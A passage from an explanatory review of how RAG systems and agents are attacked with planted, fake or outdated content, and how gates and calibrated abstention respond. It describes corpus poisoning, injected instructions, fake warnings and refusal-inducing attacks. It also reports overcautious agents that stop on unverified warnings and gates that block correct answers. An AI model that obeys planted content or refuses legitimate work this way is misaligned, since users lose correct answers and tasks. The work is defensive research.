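| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious prompt turned Gemini from the hardest model to stop into the easiest. Gemini still completed 96% of the tasks that had no notice under either prompt, so a test without an attacker would have shown no drop in its success. GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret because its success on tasks without a notice also fell, from 88% to 71%, so some of its failures may have had nothing to do with the warning.

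In one DeepSeek run, the agent reported that the metadata listed the file as approved with no restrictions, but still treated the warning as authoritative. The agent had the evidence it needed to dismiss the warning, but its prompt required it to stop at any sign of risk.

Wording sometimes mattered more than substance. In seven document tasks with a genuine legal hold, DeepSeek always stopped when the text used emphatic warnings and never stopped when it stated the hold as plain facts. The gap was smaller for the other models, and DeepSeek showed no gap in the publishing tasks. Still, the result suggests that a cautious system may obey an emphatic fake warning and also miss a genuine reason to stop if it is stated plainly.

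Xiao's remedy is a rule called Verify-Before-Abstain. If a warning comes only from an unverified source, the agent first looks for confirmation in an official record, a verification tool or the content itself. It stops if it finds confirmation and otherwise carries on, and it may mention the unverified warning. These are the shares of 15 document tasks that agents completed despite the false notice:

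| Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first prompt | Verify-Before-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

Much of the improvement comes from undoing the harm the cautious prompt caused. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the rule helped DeepSeek considerably, GPT-5.4 slightly and Gemini not at all. GPT-5.4 completed 38% of 16 publishing tasks with the rule and 50% with its ordinary prompt.

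The rule also needs reliable information to check against. Xiao supplied accurate labels of origin, and the agents could consult official records. Forging the label on the notice made little difference in the document tasks because the agents still checked the records. When Xiao changed the records, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of cases, which was the correct response to the altered records. A system that searches the open web for the agency's headquarters may have no such record to consult.

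Question-answering systems have the same weakness. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes TabooRAG, an attack that plants text to make the model refuse on safety grounds even when the retrieved pages contain the right answer. The model often answered "I don't know" because the system's prompt required that phrase for questions it could not answer. When the researchers removed that instruction, most of these answers became explicit refusals. An operator reading the logs could easily mistake the attack for a lack of evidence.

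Even a plain statement that information is missing can make a gate stop answering. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* tested gates that should abstain when a medical note does not show the order of two events. The study added one sentence to otherwise unchanged notes, stating that the necessary information had been omitted. A gate built on the language model BioClinicalBERT answered all 89 of its notes with 84% accuracy before the addition, but only three afterwards. A gate using a larger language model answered 59% of 579 notes before and none afterwards.

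The study then removed the information without saying so in the notes. The BioClinicalBERT gate abstained on none of the 81 edited notes, and its accuracy on them fell from 94% to 59%. It had apparently learned to recognise statements that evidence was missing rather than its absence. The larger model did better. It answered 28% of the most thoroughly edited notes, down from 76% before the edit. The notes were synthetic and nobody designed the added sentence as an attack, but an attacker could add a similar line to a page about the agency.

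### Reporting both kinds of error

The clinical study also offers a clear way to report what a gate gets wrong. It runs the gate on n inputs that contain the evidence and, separately, on n inputs that lack it. In each run, A is the number of inputs the gate answers and A_c the number it answers correctly:

false-abstention rate = 1 − A ÷ n (evidence present)

unsafe-answer rate = (A − A_c) ÷ n (evidence missing)

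A gate can bring its false-abstention rate to zero by always answering, or its unsafe-answer rate to zero by never answering, but neither strategy makes both rates zero. The BioClinicalBERT gate had clearly lower rates than the larger model on both measures, with 1.3% against 30% for false abstentions and 0.3% against 8.6% for unsafe answers.

That ranking depends on how the study removed the evidence. Every input used to calculate the unsafe-answer rates included a statement that something was missing. On the 81 notes where evidence was removed without such a statement, the BioClinicalBERT gate gave 33 wrong answers, an unsafe-answer rate of 41%. Reporting both error rates is therefore only as informative as the test inputs. For a relation gate, one test set should contain trusted pages that plainly answer the question, including some with suspicious wording, and the other should contain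 both planted falsehoods and planted instructions.

The rates also change from one collection to another. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compared ten defences on the same sets of documents. One of them, DRS, flagged 3.5% of clean medical documents and 15.4% of clean documents for Natural Questions. In an earlier run with a calibration error, those rates were 94.5% and 98.5%. A test that measured only how many planted documents DRS caught might have missed the error, since a defence that flags nearly every document also catches nearly every attack.

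### When a refusal is the better outcome

Defenders of strict gates reply that a false answer does more harm than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere and a user who gets a false answer has no such signal. The building-standards experiment by He supports this, since a reader could not have picked out the wrong answers by their tone. Planted passages lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers in strong terms such as "must" fell by only 4.3 points.

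Yu and colleagues make this argument for Cordon-MAS. By their averages, it answered about four percentage points fewer questions correctly than the undefended system when there was no attack. But it was wrong on about 11% of questions, compared with 47% for the undefended system. Losing four correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 36 wrong ones is a good trade. On Natural Questions, however, the same calculation gives 27 correct answers lost for 23 wrong ones avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse than a refusal.

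A wrong answer is usually worse than a blocked correct one when someone will act on the answer, a mistake would be serious, and a reliable source is within reach. If the gate blocks the width of an escape stair, an architect loses a few minutes looking it up, while a wrong width could end up in a building. The same applies to the dose of a medicine or the account number for a payment.

The reply is weaker for casual questions, where a mistake matters little, and for urgent ones, where delay can do harm. It also fails for an agent whose job is to send a notice or publish a correction, because inaction is then the harm the attacker wants. The reply also depends on the user having somewhere better to look. Someone who gets no answer about the agency's headquarters will probably search the web and may find the wrong-city page, with no gate to block it. A refusal that links to the agency's own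 page would help that user much more than "I don't know".

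## Can the relation alone separate a false answer from a true one?

A gate that classifies only how a page relates to the question gives the agency's own page and the wrong-city page the same label. Supporters and critics of relation labels disagree about how much this matters. Supporters expect planted pages to answer the question in a different way from honest ones, while critics expect an attacker to write exactly the kind of page the gate accepts.

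### How much a label changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a page is planted once the gate has labelled it:

P(planted | label) = P(label | planted) × P(planted) ÷ [P(label | planted) × P(planted) + P(label | honest) × P(honest)]

Suppose that planted pages make up 10% of what a system retrieves, and that the label "directly answers" fits 95% of planted pages and 90% of honest ones. These numbers are invented. For a page with that label, the rule gives:

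P(planted | directly answers) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

A gate that passed only pages with this label would give the model a share of planted pages half a percentage point higher than the share in the search results.

The 90% figure is probably too high for the open web, where many honest pages are background or irrelevant. If the label fitted only 40% of honest pages, a match would raise the probability to 21%. But to act on that, the operator would have to drop the pages most likely to contain the answer.

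The label "instructs the model" is far more informative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of pages contain injected instructions and that the label fits 90% of those pages. Suppose also that it fits 2.2% of harmless pages, the rate at which Ghadamyari and Habibi's gate dropped harmless instruction passages. A page with the label then has about an 82% chance of containing an injection, up from 10%. If only 1% of pages contained injections, the label would raise the chance to 29%.

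The difference comes from the ratio between the two rates, which is about 41 for "instructs the model" and 1.06 for "directly answers". Honest pages rarely need to address an AI, so an attacker who injects instructions has to write something unusual. Planting a falsehood only requires answering the question, which is also what the user wants from an honest page. A relation label can therefore expose injected instructions and remove irrelevant pages, but it cannot expose a plainly written false answer.

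### Pages that fit the question too well

One objection to this argument is that a gate could treat a close match as a warning, because real planted pages often match the question more closely than honest pages do. In PoisonedRAG, for example, each planted text began with the question itself.

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind on two standard search collections, SciFact and NFCorpus. For each query, they planted five documents that each contained the whole query. The filter dropped any document that covered at least 95% of the query's words, with rarer words counting for more. It removed all the planted documents from the top ten results.

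The table gives the quality of the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, which rewards a search for putting relevant documents near the top:

| Collection | No attack, no filter | No attack, filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.465 | 0.440 | 0.183 | 0.440 |
| NFCorpus | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

On SciFact the filter did little harm and undid most of the damage from the attack. On NFCorpus it halved the quality of the ranking when there was no attack, and even under attack the ranking was slightly better without it. The likely reason is query length. Without common words, a SciFact query averages about eight words and an NFCorpus query two or three. Few genuine documents repeat eight words of a query, but almost any good document on a two-word topic contains both words.

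The researchers caution that the 95% threshold suits this attack. When the planted documents contained only four words from each query, at least one still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact queries and 22% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% reduced those rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but it also reduced ranking quality without an attack to 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the search nearly useless. The study measured only what the search returned, so the effect of the threshold on answers is unknown.

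The repeated question also makes some published defences look better than they are. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* surveys 21 evaluations of defences against planted passages. At least eight, including the SeCon-RAG evaluation by Si and colleagues, used passages that contained the target question word for word. Another five used passages with a different giveaway, such as an unusual length or a repeated fragment.

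To measure how much the question helps a detector, the study deleted only the question from each original PoisonedRAG passage. The retriever still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, a published filter that checks how predictable a passage's wording is and how similar it is to the question, missed 19% of the planted passages before the deletion and 76% afterwards. It flagged about 6% of clean passages in both cases.

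A trivial detector that looked for the question's wording caught all the original poisoned passages and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of clean ones. When the question was removed from the poisoned passages, the detector missed 88% of them. A near-perfect score on passages that contain the question is therefore no evidence that a defence responds to what the passages claim.

### Falsehoods made from familiar parts

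A gate could ignore the wording and check whether a claim fits what the system already holds. The gate on the debating agents' shared memory in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* does this with the score:

ρ = c × (w_g g + w_b b + w_r κ) × (1 − γ)

Here c is the credibility of whoever wrote the claim, g measures whether the memory already contains the two things the claim connects, b measures how closely they are already linked, and κ measures whether the relation suits them. The w terms are weights, and γ is a penalty for contradicting a stored claim. The gate accepts a claim if its score is at least the median score of previously accepted claims.

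The gate initially rejected none of the 122 planted claims. A heavier penalty for contradicting a well-supported claim raised that number to three.

A threshold high enough to stop the false claims would also have blocked nearly half of the true answers. Those answers mentioned something new to the memory, and true claims of that kind score below the false ones. After the repairs, the false claims scored about 0.44, well above the threshold of 0.20. Restatements of stored facts scored 0.83, so a stricter threshold could have separated the false claims only from true claims that the memory already held. The headquarters of a small agency is likely to be new to a system's memory too.

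### News that a model cannot check

Recent events are harder still, because they may have happened after the model's training ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied systems that read the news and forecast share prices or the outcomes of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For each question, a language model wrote a news report of an invented event that favoured one outcome. The reports contained no forecasts and no instructions to the forecasting model.

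When the researchers put one such article among the five passages a model read, the model reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had contradicted the article, and 74% on prediction-market questions. Rerunning the share-price forecasts without the article reversed 17%. A genuine article in the same position changed about a fifth of decisions, so the invented event had a much larger effect than simply adding another document did.

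The researchers then showed each passage by itself to four recent models and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 97.9% of the invented articles but also 45.7% of the genuine passages. If one page in ten is planted, a flagged page has only a 19% chance of being planted. The share of genuine passages flagged ranged from 20% with GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% with Claude Sonnet 5.

Used as a filter, the same check removed 99.7% of invented articles and cut reversals of share-price forecasts from 74% to 23% in the system tested. It also removed 34.2% of the genuine passages and 47% of genuine articles with fresh news, a serious loss for a system meant to read the news.

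An attacker can also alter a real article instead of inventing an event. Zhang and Stadie took genuine articles for 46 questions and changed one fact in each. The filter removed 34.8% of the altered articles, almost the same rate as for genuine passages. The two rates come from different samples, but they suggest that the models did not detect the change. By Bayes' rule, a flag would raise the probability that an article was altered from 10% to only 10.2%, which makes it even less informative than the invented "directly answers" label. However, the altered articles were less persuasive than the invented ones and reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter.

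### Outdated pages as accidental poison

A page can become false without being edited. For example, a directory entry with the agency's previous address became false when the agency moved to Eastmere. If a gate's only inputs are the question and the page, it must return the same label before and after the move, because neither input has changed. Its label therefore cannot depend on whether the answer is still true.

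Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions on medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. When a model answered a question correctly without retrieval, they gave it a document supporting the old answer. Without any instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use evidence but often failed to notice that it was out of date.

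The researchers tested the effect of the date separately from the wording by giving models the same document and question and changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. Each of the 50 questions was tested with one date before the official change and one after it. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer on all 50 questions. Llama-3.1-70B switched on 47 when the statement was in prose and on all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. The information that changed the answers was the document's period of validity, which a relation label does not record.

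Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking pages by date and by signs that a newer rule had replaced them, as well as by relevance. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. This ranking helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated page. An attacker can exploit a preference for recent pages by putting a recent date on a false one.

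### What competing claims add

The best reply to the critics is that all these results concern labels assigned to one page at a time. Comparing competing claims may reveal information that the separate labels don't contain.

Zhang and Stadie found some support for this. They showed models five passages together and told them that exactly one was fabricated. The models picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The same models had flagged almost half of the genuine passages when they saw them one at a time, but they could usually tell which of the five was least plausible. However, an operator would not know that exactly one page was false, and the test used wholly invented articles, which are easier to recognise than genuine articles with one altered fact.

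Bayes' rule also shows how contradiction could help. Suppose, using invented figures, that another retrieved page contradicts 90% of planted pages but only 20% of honest ones. Finding a contradiction then raises the probability that a page was planted from 10% to 33%, which is a useful warning and a much stronger one than "directly answers" gives.

But the agency's own page and the wrong-city page contradict each other equally, so a contradiction graph can only separate them by the number of passages on each side or by search rank. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tested its own implementation of ReliabilityRAG's graph with five planted passages for each question and ten passages to judge. On Natural Questions, the graph missed 94% of the planted passages and dropped 46% of the clean ones. This is not a fair test of ReliabilityRAG's guarantees, which assume that planted pages are a minority, but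 it shows how comparing passages can favour the wrong side when that assumption fails.

The main result of *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* is the strongest evidence for the reply. Three AI agents debated each question for two rounds, using a shared memory of facts taken from long conversations, and a judge wrote the final answer. For each of 122 questions, the researchers planted a false claim that contradicted the true one and was dated 30 days after it. The memory ranked competing claims partly by date, which favoured the false one.

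In one version of the system, the memory passed only the top-ranked claim to the agents. In the other, it passed on all the competing claims and let the agents decide. Passing on all the claims raised the answer score from 0.116 to 0.456 out of 1, where the score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. It also reduced successful attacks from 22 to seven, at almost the same cost. The answer score improved far more than the number of successful attacks fell, probably because the single-claim version often hid the true answer even when the agents did not adopt the false one.

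This is good evidence against letting a simple rule choose between claims before the model sees them. It is weaker evidence that the relation between the claims was enough to identify the true one. The agents also saw who had written each claim, its trust score, how much evidence supported it and whether a later claim had replaced it. They may have used that information, some of which is provenance, to choose between claims that contradicted each other equally.

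The benefit also depended on both claims reaching the agents. An earlier test considered at most 40 stored claims per question and found the planted contradiction for only 12 of 51 attacked questions. The answer score gain on those 51 was 0.084. Raising the limit to 200 made the contradiction available for 40 of them. On HotpotQA, the gain was clear only for questions where a conflict reached the agents. All the tests used one language model and false claims written from templates, so a more skilful attacker might do better.

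Models can also notice a conflict and still respond badly to it. Zhang and Stadie gave forecasting models two invented articles that argued for opposite outcomes. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, yet none of 614 explanations expressed uncertainty about the direction. Reading the articles made the models more decisive. Only 31% of their forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% when they had read neither article.

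A similar problem appeared in a larger system, the AIA Forecaster, which Zhang and Stadie rebuilt from its published description. It combines the forecasts of ten agents under a supervisor. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. This comparison gave a good reason for doubt, but the system had no rule for using it. The supervisor could replace the agents' average only when the supervisor's confidence was high, which happened in ten of 300 runs.

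### An experiment with matched pages

The dispute would be easier to settle with true and false pages that match in style, directness and source. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* comes close to this. Its hardest test used real passages edited to change only the fact the attacker cared about, with lengths matched to those of clean passages. On Natural Questions, the paper's own detector ranked a planted passage above a clean one 51.8% of the time, barely better than chance. At its normal threshold, it missed 95% of the planted passages, even though the retriever returned 86% of them. However, the detector relied on features such as length, wording and similarity, and did not use relation labels.

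A direct test of a relation gate could use real pages that plainly answer questions about facts too recent for the model to have learned in training. The facts should be real because the way people write about them might carry some trace of which answer is true. If the researchers invented the facts and tossed a coin to decide which answer was true, no gate could do better than chance, so the result would be known in advance.

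For each true page, the researchers would make a false twin with a different answer. They would rewrite both pages in the same way, since the gate might otherwise detect the editing. Both pages would appear under the same web domain, with the same date and search rank. The gate would judge each page separately, and the researchers would count how often it gave the false twin the more suspicious score. A rate near 50% would support the critics. A rate well above that, on questions the model could not answer from memory, would show that a page's relation to the question can carry information about truth.

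Next, the researchers could add competing pages and vary whether the honest ones were in the minority, equal in number or in the majority. Adding accurate dates and records of origin in separate steps would show how much of any improvement came from comparing the claims and how much from knowing who made them and when.

The test should also include genuine corrections. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* never compared planted passages with legitimate updates, although some attacks present false claims as the latest data. A false announcement that the agency has moved to Westholt and a true one that it has moved to Eastmere would both contradict every older page. A gate that stopped the false announcement by rejecting anything that contradicts established pages would also block the true one.

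## Can calibration put the boundary in the right place?

Even if a gate cannot distinguish true announcements from false ones, its threshold determines how many of each it blocks. Supporters of calibration argue that over-blocking results largely from badly set thresholds, and that a gate with reliable scores can limit blocking to cases where it does more good than harm. Critics reply that scores are reliable only on data similar to the data used to calibrate them, and that attackers choose what the gate reads.

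A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Among draft answers that a calibrated gate gives a 20% chance of being false, 20% are false. A calibrated score can still fail to separate false drafts from true ones. If 10% of all drafts are false, a gate that gives every draft a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which drafts to block.

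### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a gate estimates the chance p that a draft answer is false. Let C_false be the cost of giving a false answer and C_block the cost of withholding a correct one. Giving the answer has an expected cost of p × C_false, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_false)

If a false answer does four times as much harm as blocking a correct one, the gate should block any answer whose risk of being false is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. If it does 99 times as much harm, as it might for the width of an escape stair, the threshold drops to 1%.

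The same costs can show whether a gate is worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gate stops 80% of attacks and blocks 5% of clean questions. A blocked answer costs 1, a false answer costs 4, and every attack succeeds without the gate. These are the totals for 1,000 questions:

| | 1% of questions attacked | 2% of questions attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without the gate | 10 × 4 = 40 | 20 × 4 = 80 |
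| Cost of attacks that pass the gate | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Cost of blocked clean questions | 990 × 5% = 49.5 | 980 × 5% = 49 |
| Total cost with the gate | 57.5 | 65 |

The gate does more harm than good at 1% and more good than harm at 2%. If it stops a share s of attacks and blocks a share b of clean questions, it breaks even when the share of attacked questions is:

b × C_block ÷ (s × C_false + b × C_block) = 0.05 ÷ (3.2 + 0.05) ≈ 1.5%

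This favors the gate because it assumes the user gets the right answer whenever the gate stops an attack. If the system abstains instead, each stopped attack saves 3 rather than 4, and the break-even share rises to about 2%.

The share of attacked questions also affects what a score means. Suppose a developer calibrates a gate on a test set in which half the questions are attacked, and the gate gives a draft a 90% chance of being false. If only 1% of real questions are attacked, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 8%. If giving a false answer is four times as bad as blocking a correct one, the system should give the draft as its answer, although the uncorrected score is far above the 20% threshold. The operator can make this correction only with an estimate of the share of real questions that are attacked.

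### A budget for blocked answers

An operator who can't estimate the harm from each kind of error or the share of attacks can instead set a limit on how many correct answers the gate blocks. For a limit of 2%, the operator runs the gate on held-out questions that a trusted page plainly answers and chooses the threshold that blocks 2% of the correct answers. This requires no examples of attacks, so the operator doesn't have to guess what attackers will do, but it also doesn't show how many attacks the gate will stop.

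The held-out set needs to be large. At its more lenient threshold, Ghadamyari and Habibi's gate dropped four of 186 harmless passages, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

Conformal prediction turns a budget of this kind into a guarantee. Suppose the operator has n held-out clean questions, each with a suspicion score, and will accept an error rate of α. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and α at 10%, k is 90. If a new question comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

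The guarantee holds however poor the scoring model is, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability.

### Separate sets for support and refutation

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply this method to passages that support or refute a claim. Their procedure has four steps:

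1. An NLI model gives each passage a probability of supporting the claim and a probability of contradicting it.
2. For each held-out claim, the system records the highest support probability among the passages labelled as supporting it.
3. It sets a threshold that a share of at least 1 − α of the held-out claims reach.
4. For a new claim, every passage that reaches the threshold goes into the supporting set.

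The system builds the refuting set in the same way, with its own threshold. If the retrieved passages include one that truly supports the claim, the supporting set has at least a 1 − α chance of containing such a passage. This limits one kind of false block, where a gate drops every page that supports a correct answer. If a claim has evidence on both sides, both sets have at least a 1 − 2α chance of containing valid evidence together.

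The main test used VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with passages from different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. One revision gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. The system correctly placed the first in the supporting set and the second in the refuting set, which shows that NLI can detect a very small edit.

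Jenkins and Cardei calibrated the thresholds on 2,000 claims and tested them on another 2,000. With α at 10%, the supporting set contained a valid passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one, and the refuting set did so for 92.9%. With a fixed cut-off of 0.7, the figures were 75.2% and 54.2%. But calibration also increased the average supporting set from 1.7 passages to 3.3, and a smaller share of those passages were truly supportive.

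A fixed cut-off tuned on the test data did about as well as the conformal method, but the conformal method finds a suitable cut-off without using the test answers.

The right threshold varied greatly between collections. With α at 10%, the minimum support probability for keeping a passage was 8% on VitaminC but about 60% on FEVER, another collection of claims to verify. When the researchers used the FEVER threshold on VitaminC, the supporting set contained a valid passage only 78% of the time, below the 90% target. Even thresholds calibrated on FEVER fell short on other FEVER claims, by up to 12.7 percentage points. These tests included no attacks, so ordinary variation between claims was enough to weaken the guarantee.

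The guarantee also doesn't cover the system's verdict on the claim. When both sets contain passages, the system picks the side with the highest probability. In the earlier example, the agency's page supported "Eastmere" with a score of 0.96 and the wrong-city page contradicted it with the same score, so the system would abstain. If the attacker worded the false page a little more directly and raised its score to 0.97, the system would judge the claim refuted, even though both sets would still contain exactly the pages they should.

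A small trial with live retrieval also produced poor verdicts. The system checked 194 claims taken from a language model's answers to 60 questions. For 142 of them, the retrieved passages contained no evidence either way, but the system never abstained. The low threshold carried over from VitaminC probably let weak matches through. Jenkins and Cardei warn that including the right evidence doesn't make a claim true.

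### Training on the same question with different evidence

Changing the threshold cannot fix a bad confidence ranking. Researchers can assess the ranking separately by plotting the share of answers that are wrong against coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Coverage increases as the system answers questions in order from most to least confident. An operator can read from the curve how many questions the system must decline to keep errors below a chosen level.

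Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, try to improve this ranking by teaching a model how its chance of success depends on the evidence. They created several versions of each question, with evidence ranging from almost none to everything needed. They had the model answer each version ten times, then trained it to predict its success rate on that version before answering.

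The model is prompted to choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information). As in a typed decision model, the raw scores for the two allowed choices are converted into probabilities, and the probability of A is the model's confidence.

Ordinary calibration would not be enough. Suppose a model always succeeds with one version of a question and always fails with another. If it reports 50% confidence both times, it is calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't change with the evidence. Li and colleagues therefore define evidence-state calibration, which also requires that when the evidence changes, the model's confidence changes by as much as its success rate.

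They tested the method, called SuffiCE, on two sets of medical diagnosis problems (MIMIC and MedQA) and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. These are the shares of correct answers when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about:

| Question set | Top 10%, before training | Top 10%, after training | Top 50%, before training | Top 50%, after training |
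|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 97.2% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| MedQA | 93.7% | 99.1% | 65.4% | 74.0% |
| MuSiQue | 55.2% | 68.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |

The ranking improved on all three test sets, although each had only 60 to 80 problems. Almost a third of the MuSiQue answers were still wrong at 10% coverage. Better calibration can identify hard questions without improving the model's ability to answer them.

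The most useful result for gates concerns pages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. Some MuSiQue questions need three facts in sequence. When the model had only the first two, it succeeded just 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence in these cases from 71% to 16%. A gate with this ability would be less likely to mistake the agency's background page for an answer.

The main experiments used incomplete evidence, not planted falsehoods. Adding planted pages to the training might help, but it could not teach the model to tell apart pages that look the same. Suppose ten pages plainly state an agency's headquarters, and nine are honest while one is false but looks no different. Training would push the model towards 90% confidence in all ten, because nine of the ten answers are correct. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as blocking a correct one, the system should answer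 whenever its confidence is above 80%. It would therefore answer from the false page too, even though its confidence was perfectly calibrated.

### Teaching a model when to abstain

Another approach trains the model that writes the answer to abstain by itself, so the operator has no threshold to set. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, give the model three versions of each question. The first contains pages that support the correct answer g, the second adds distracting pages, and the third contains only the distracting pages. The model learns to answer the first two and to reply "Insufficient information" (a₀) to the third. Training minimises:

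L = ℓ(g; support) + α × ℓ(g; support and distractors) + γ × ℓ(a₀; distractors only)

Each ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the desired reply a lower probability. The researchers set α to 1 and γ to 0.5. This α is a weight and is unrelated to the conformal error rate. Without the last term, training would not penalise a model for guessing when the evidence is missing.

They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 2,147 of these triplets and tested it on 863 other questions from four collections. The table gives the averages across the collections:

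| Training | Correct when support was present | Answered when support was absent |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Abstention only | 0% | 0% |
| Abstention taught on unrelated pages | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Full method | 66.1% | 0% |

This is the strongest evidence that a system can learn to abstain without losing correct answers. The trained model also almost never abstained when support was present, so its remaining errors were wrong answers rather than blocked answers. The comparison with unrelated pages suggests the model needs to practise abstaining on pages that seem relevant. Two other small models, from the Llama and Mistral families, gave nearly the same results.

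The boundary was much less accurate for incomplete evidence. When the pages contained one of the necessary facts but not the rest, the model still answered 83% of the time. On three sets of examples constructed to have insufficient evidence, it answered between 76.5% and 99.3% of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognise failed searches, not insufficient evidence in general.

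A plainly stated falsehood would be even harder. If the researchers used the agency's own page as support and a page naming the wrong city as the distractor, the model would have to answer from the first and abstain on the second, although both state a location in the same way. It could learn to do this by memorising where the headquarters is or by relying on an accidental difference in the writing, but neither would help with an agency it had not seen before.

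### Reading the model's internal signals

A language model may write an answer even when its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, indicate that its evidence is missing or contradictory. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that applies logistic regression to the activations from one layer at the prompt's last token. It chooses one of three labels: answer, refuse or conflict.

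The researchers made three sets of five documents for each of 2,391 questions. One set contained a document with the answer, one contained no answer, and one contained two documents with different answers. They replaced the names in the documents with fictional ones so that models could not rely on memory.

Across 16 models, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%. An NLI model that read only the text scored 37%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. The overall figures hide a substantial number of blocked answers, though. The researchers broke down the results for three of the models:

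| Model | Answerable sets given the wrong label, prompts | Answerable sets given the wrong label, classifier | Other sets labelled "answer", prompts | Other sets labelled "answer", classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 31% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 27% | 15% | 28% | 8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 59% | 14% | 19% | 6% |

For OLMo, the classifier greatly reduced both kinds of error, but it would still block about one answerable set in seven. By the break-even formula, it would be worth using only if at least about 3.6% of questions had missing or conflicting evidence. This assumes that a false answer is four times as bad as a blocked one and that the model would otherwise answer all of those questions wrongly. Retrieval often fails, so many systems probably exceed that share even when nobody attacks them.

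Errors fell further when the classifier kept only the most confident half of its predictions and declined the rest. Its average accuracy across 12 models was then 94%, and it labelled only 1.3% of the unanswerable and conflicting sets as answerable.

These results may not carry over well to real searches. In every conflict set, the two conflicting documents were near-copies with one name changed, which may have given the classifier a shortcut. Accuracy also fell with longer inputs. With Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier trained on inputs of five documents fell from 84% accuracy to 68% on inputs of 20. The study didn't test attackers who write text to alter the internal signals.

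Even a perfect classifier would label the evidence on the agency's headquarters as conflicting. That label would help a system that then looks for a better source, but a system that abstains on every conflict, as SURE-RAG's rule requires, would still block the plain answer.

### Calibration under attack

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested whether the confidence scores of typed decision models stay reliable when a page contains a false claim. They built 1,440 simulated web pages, each with a small calculation and buttons for the possible answers. A page might give A as 2 and B as 3 and ask whether A is greater than B.

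Each page also had a comment from an outsider, which was harmless in the clean version. In one poisoned version, the comment presented a false conclusion as verified, such as "A > B is true". In the other, it misinterpreted the data, for example by saying that A means −2 and B means −3. The original numbers stayed on the page, so the model could always work out the right answer.

The researchers sorted each model's decisions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

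ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N is the total. An error of zero means confidence matched accuracy in every bin.

| Model | Clean pages | False conclusion | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 2.2% | 47.2% | 41.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 52.8% |
| Luna Decisions | 3.4% | 45.7% | 11.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.3% | 46.9% | 38.6% |

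All four models were well calibrated on clean pages and became worse under each attack. How much worse depended on the attack as well as the model. Jev 1.14 did fairly well on false conclusions but had the largest error of all on false interpretations, so testing only false conclusions would have been badly misleading.

Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. For Jev 1.13, the researchers counted the decisions at or above two confidence levels and how many of them were wrong:

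| Pages | Decisions kept at 0.8 | Wrong | Decisions kept at 0.95 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
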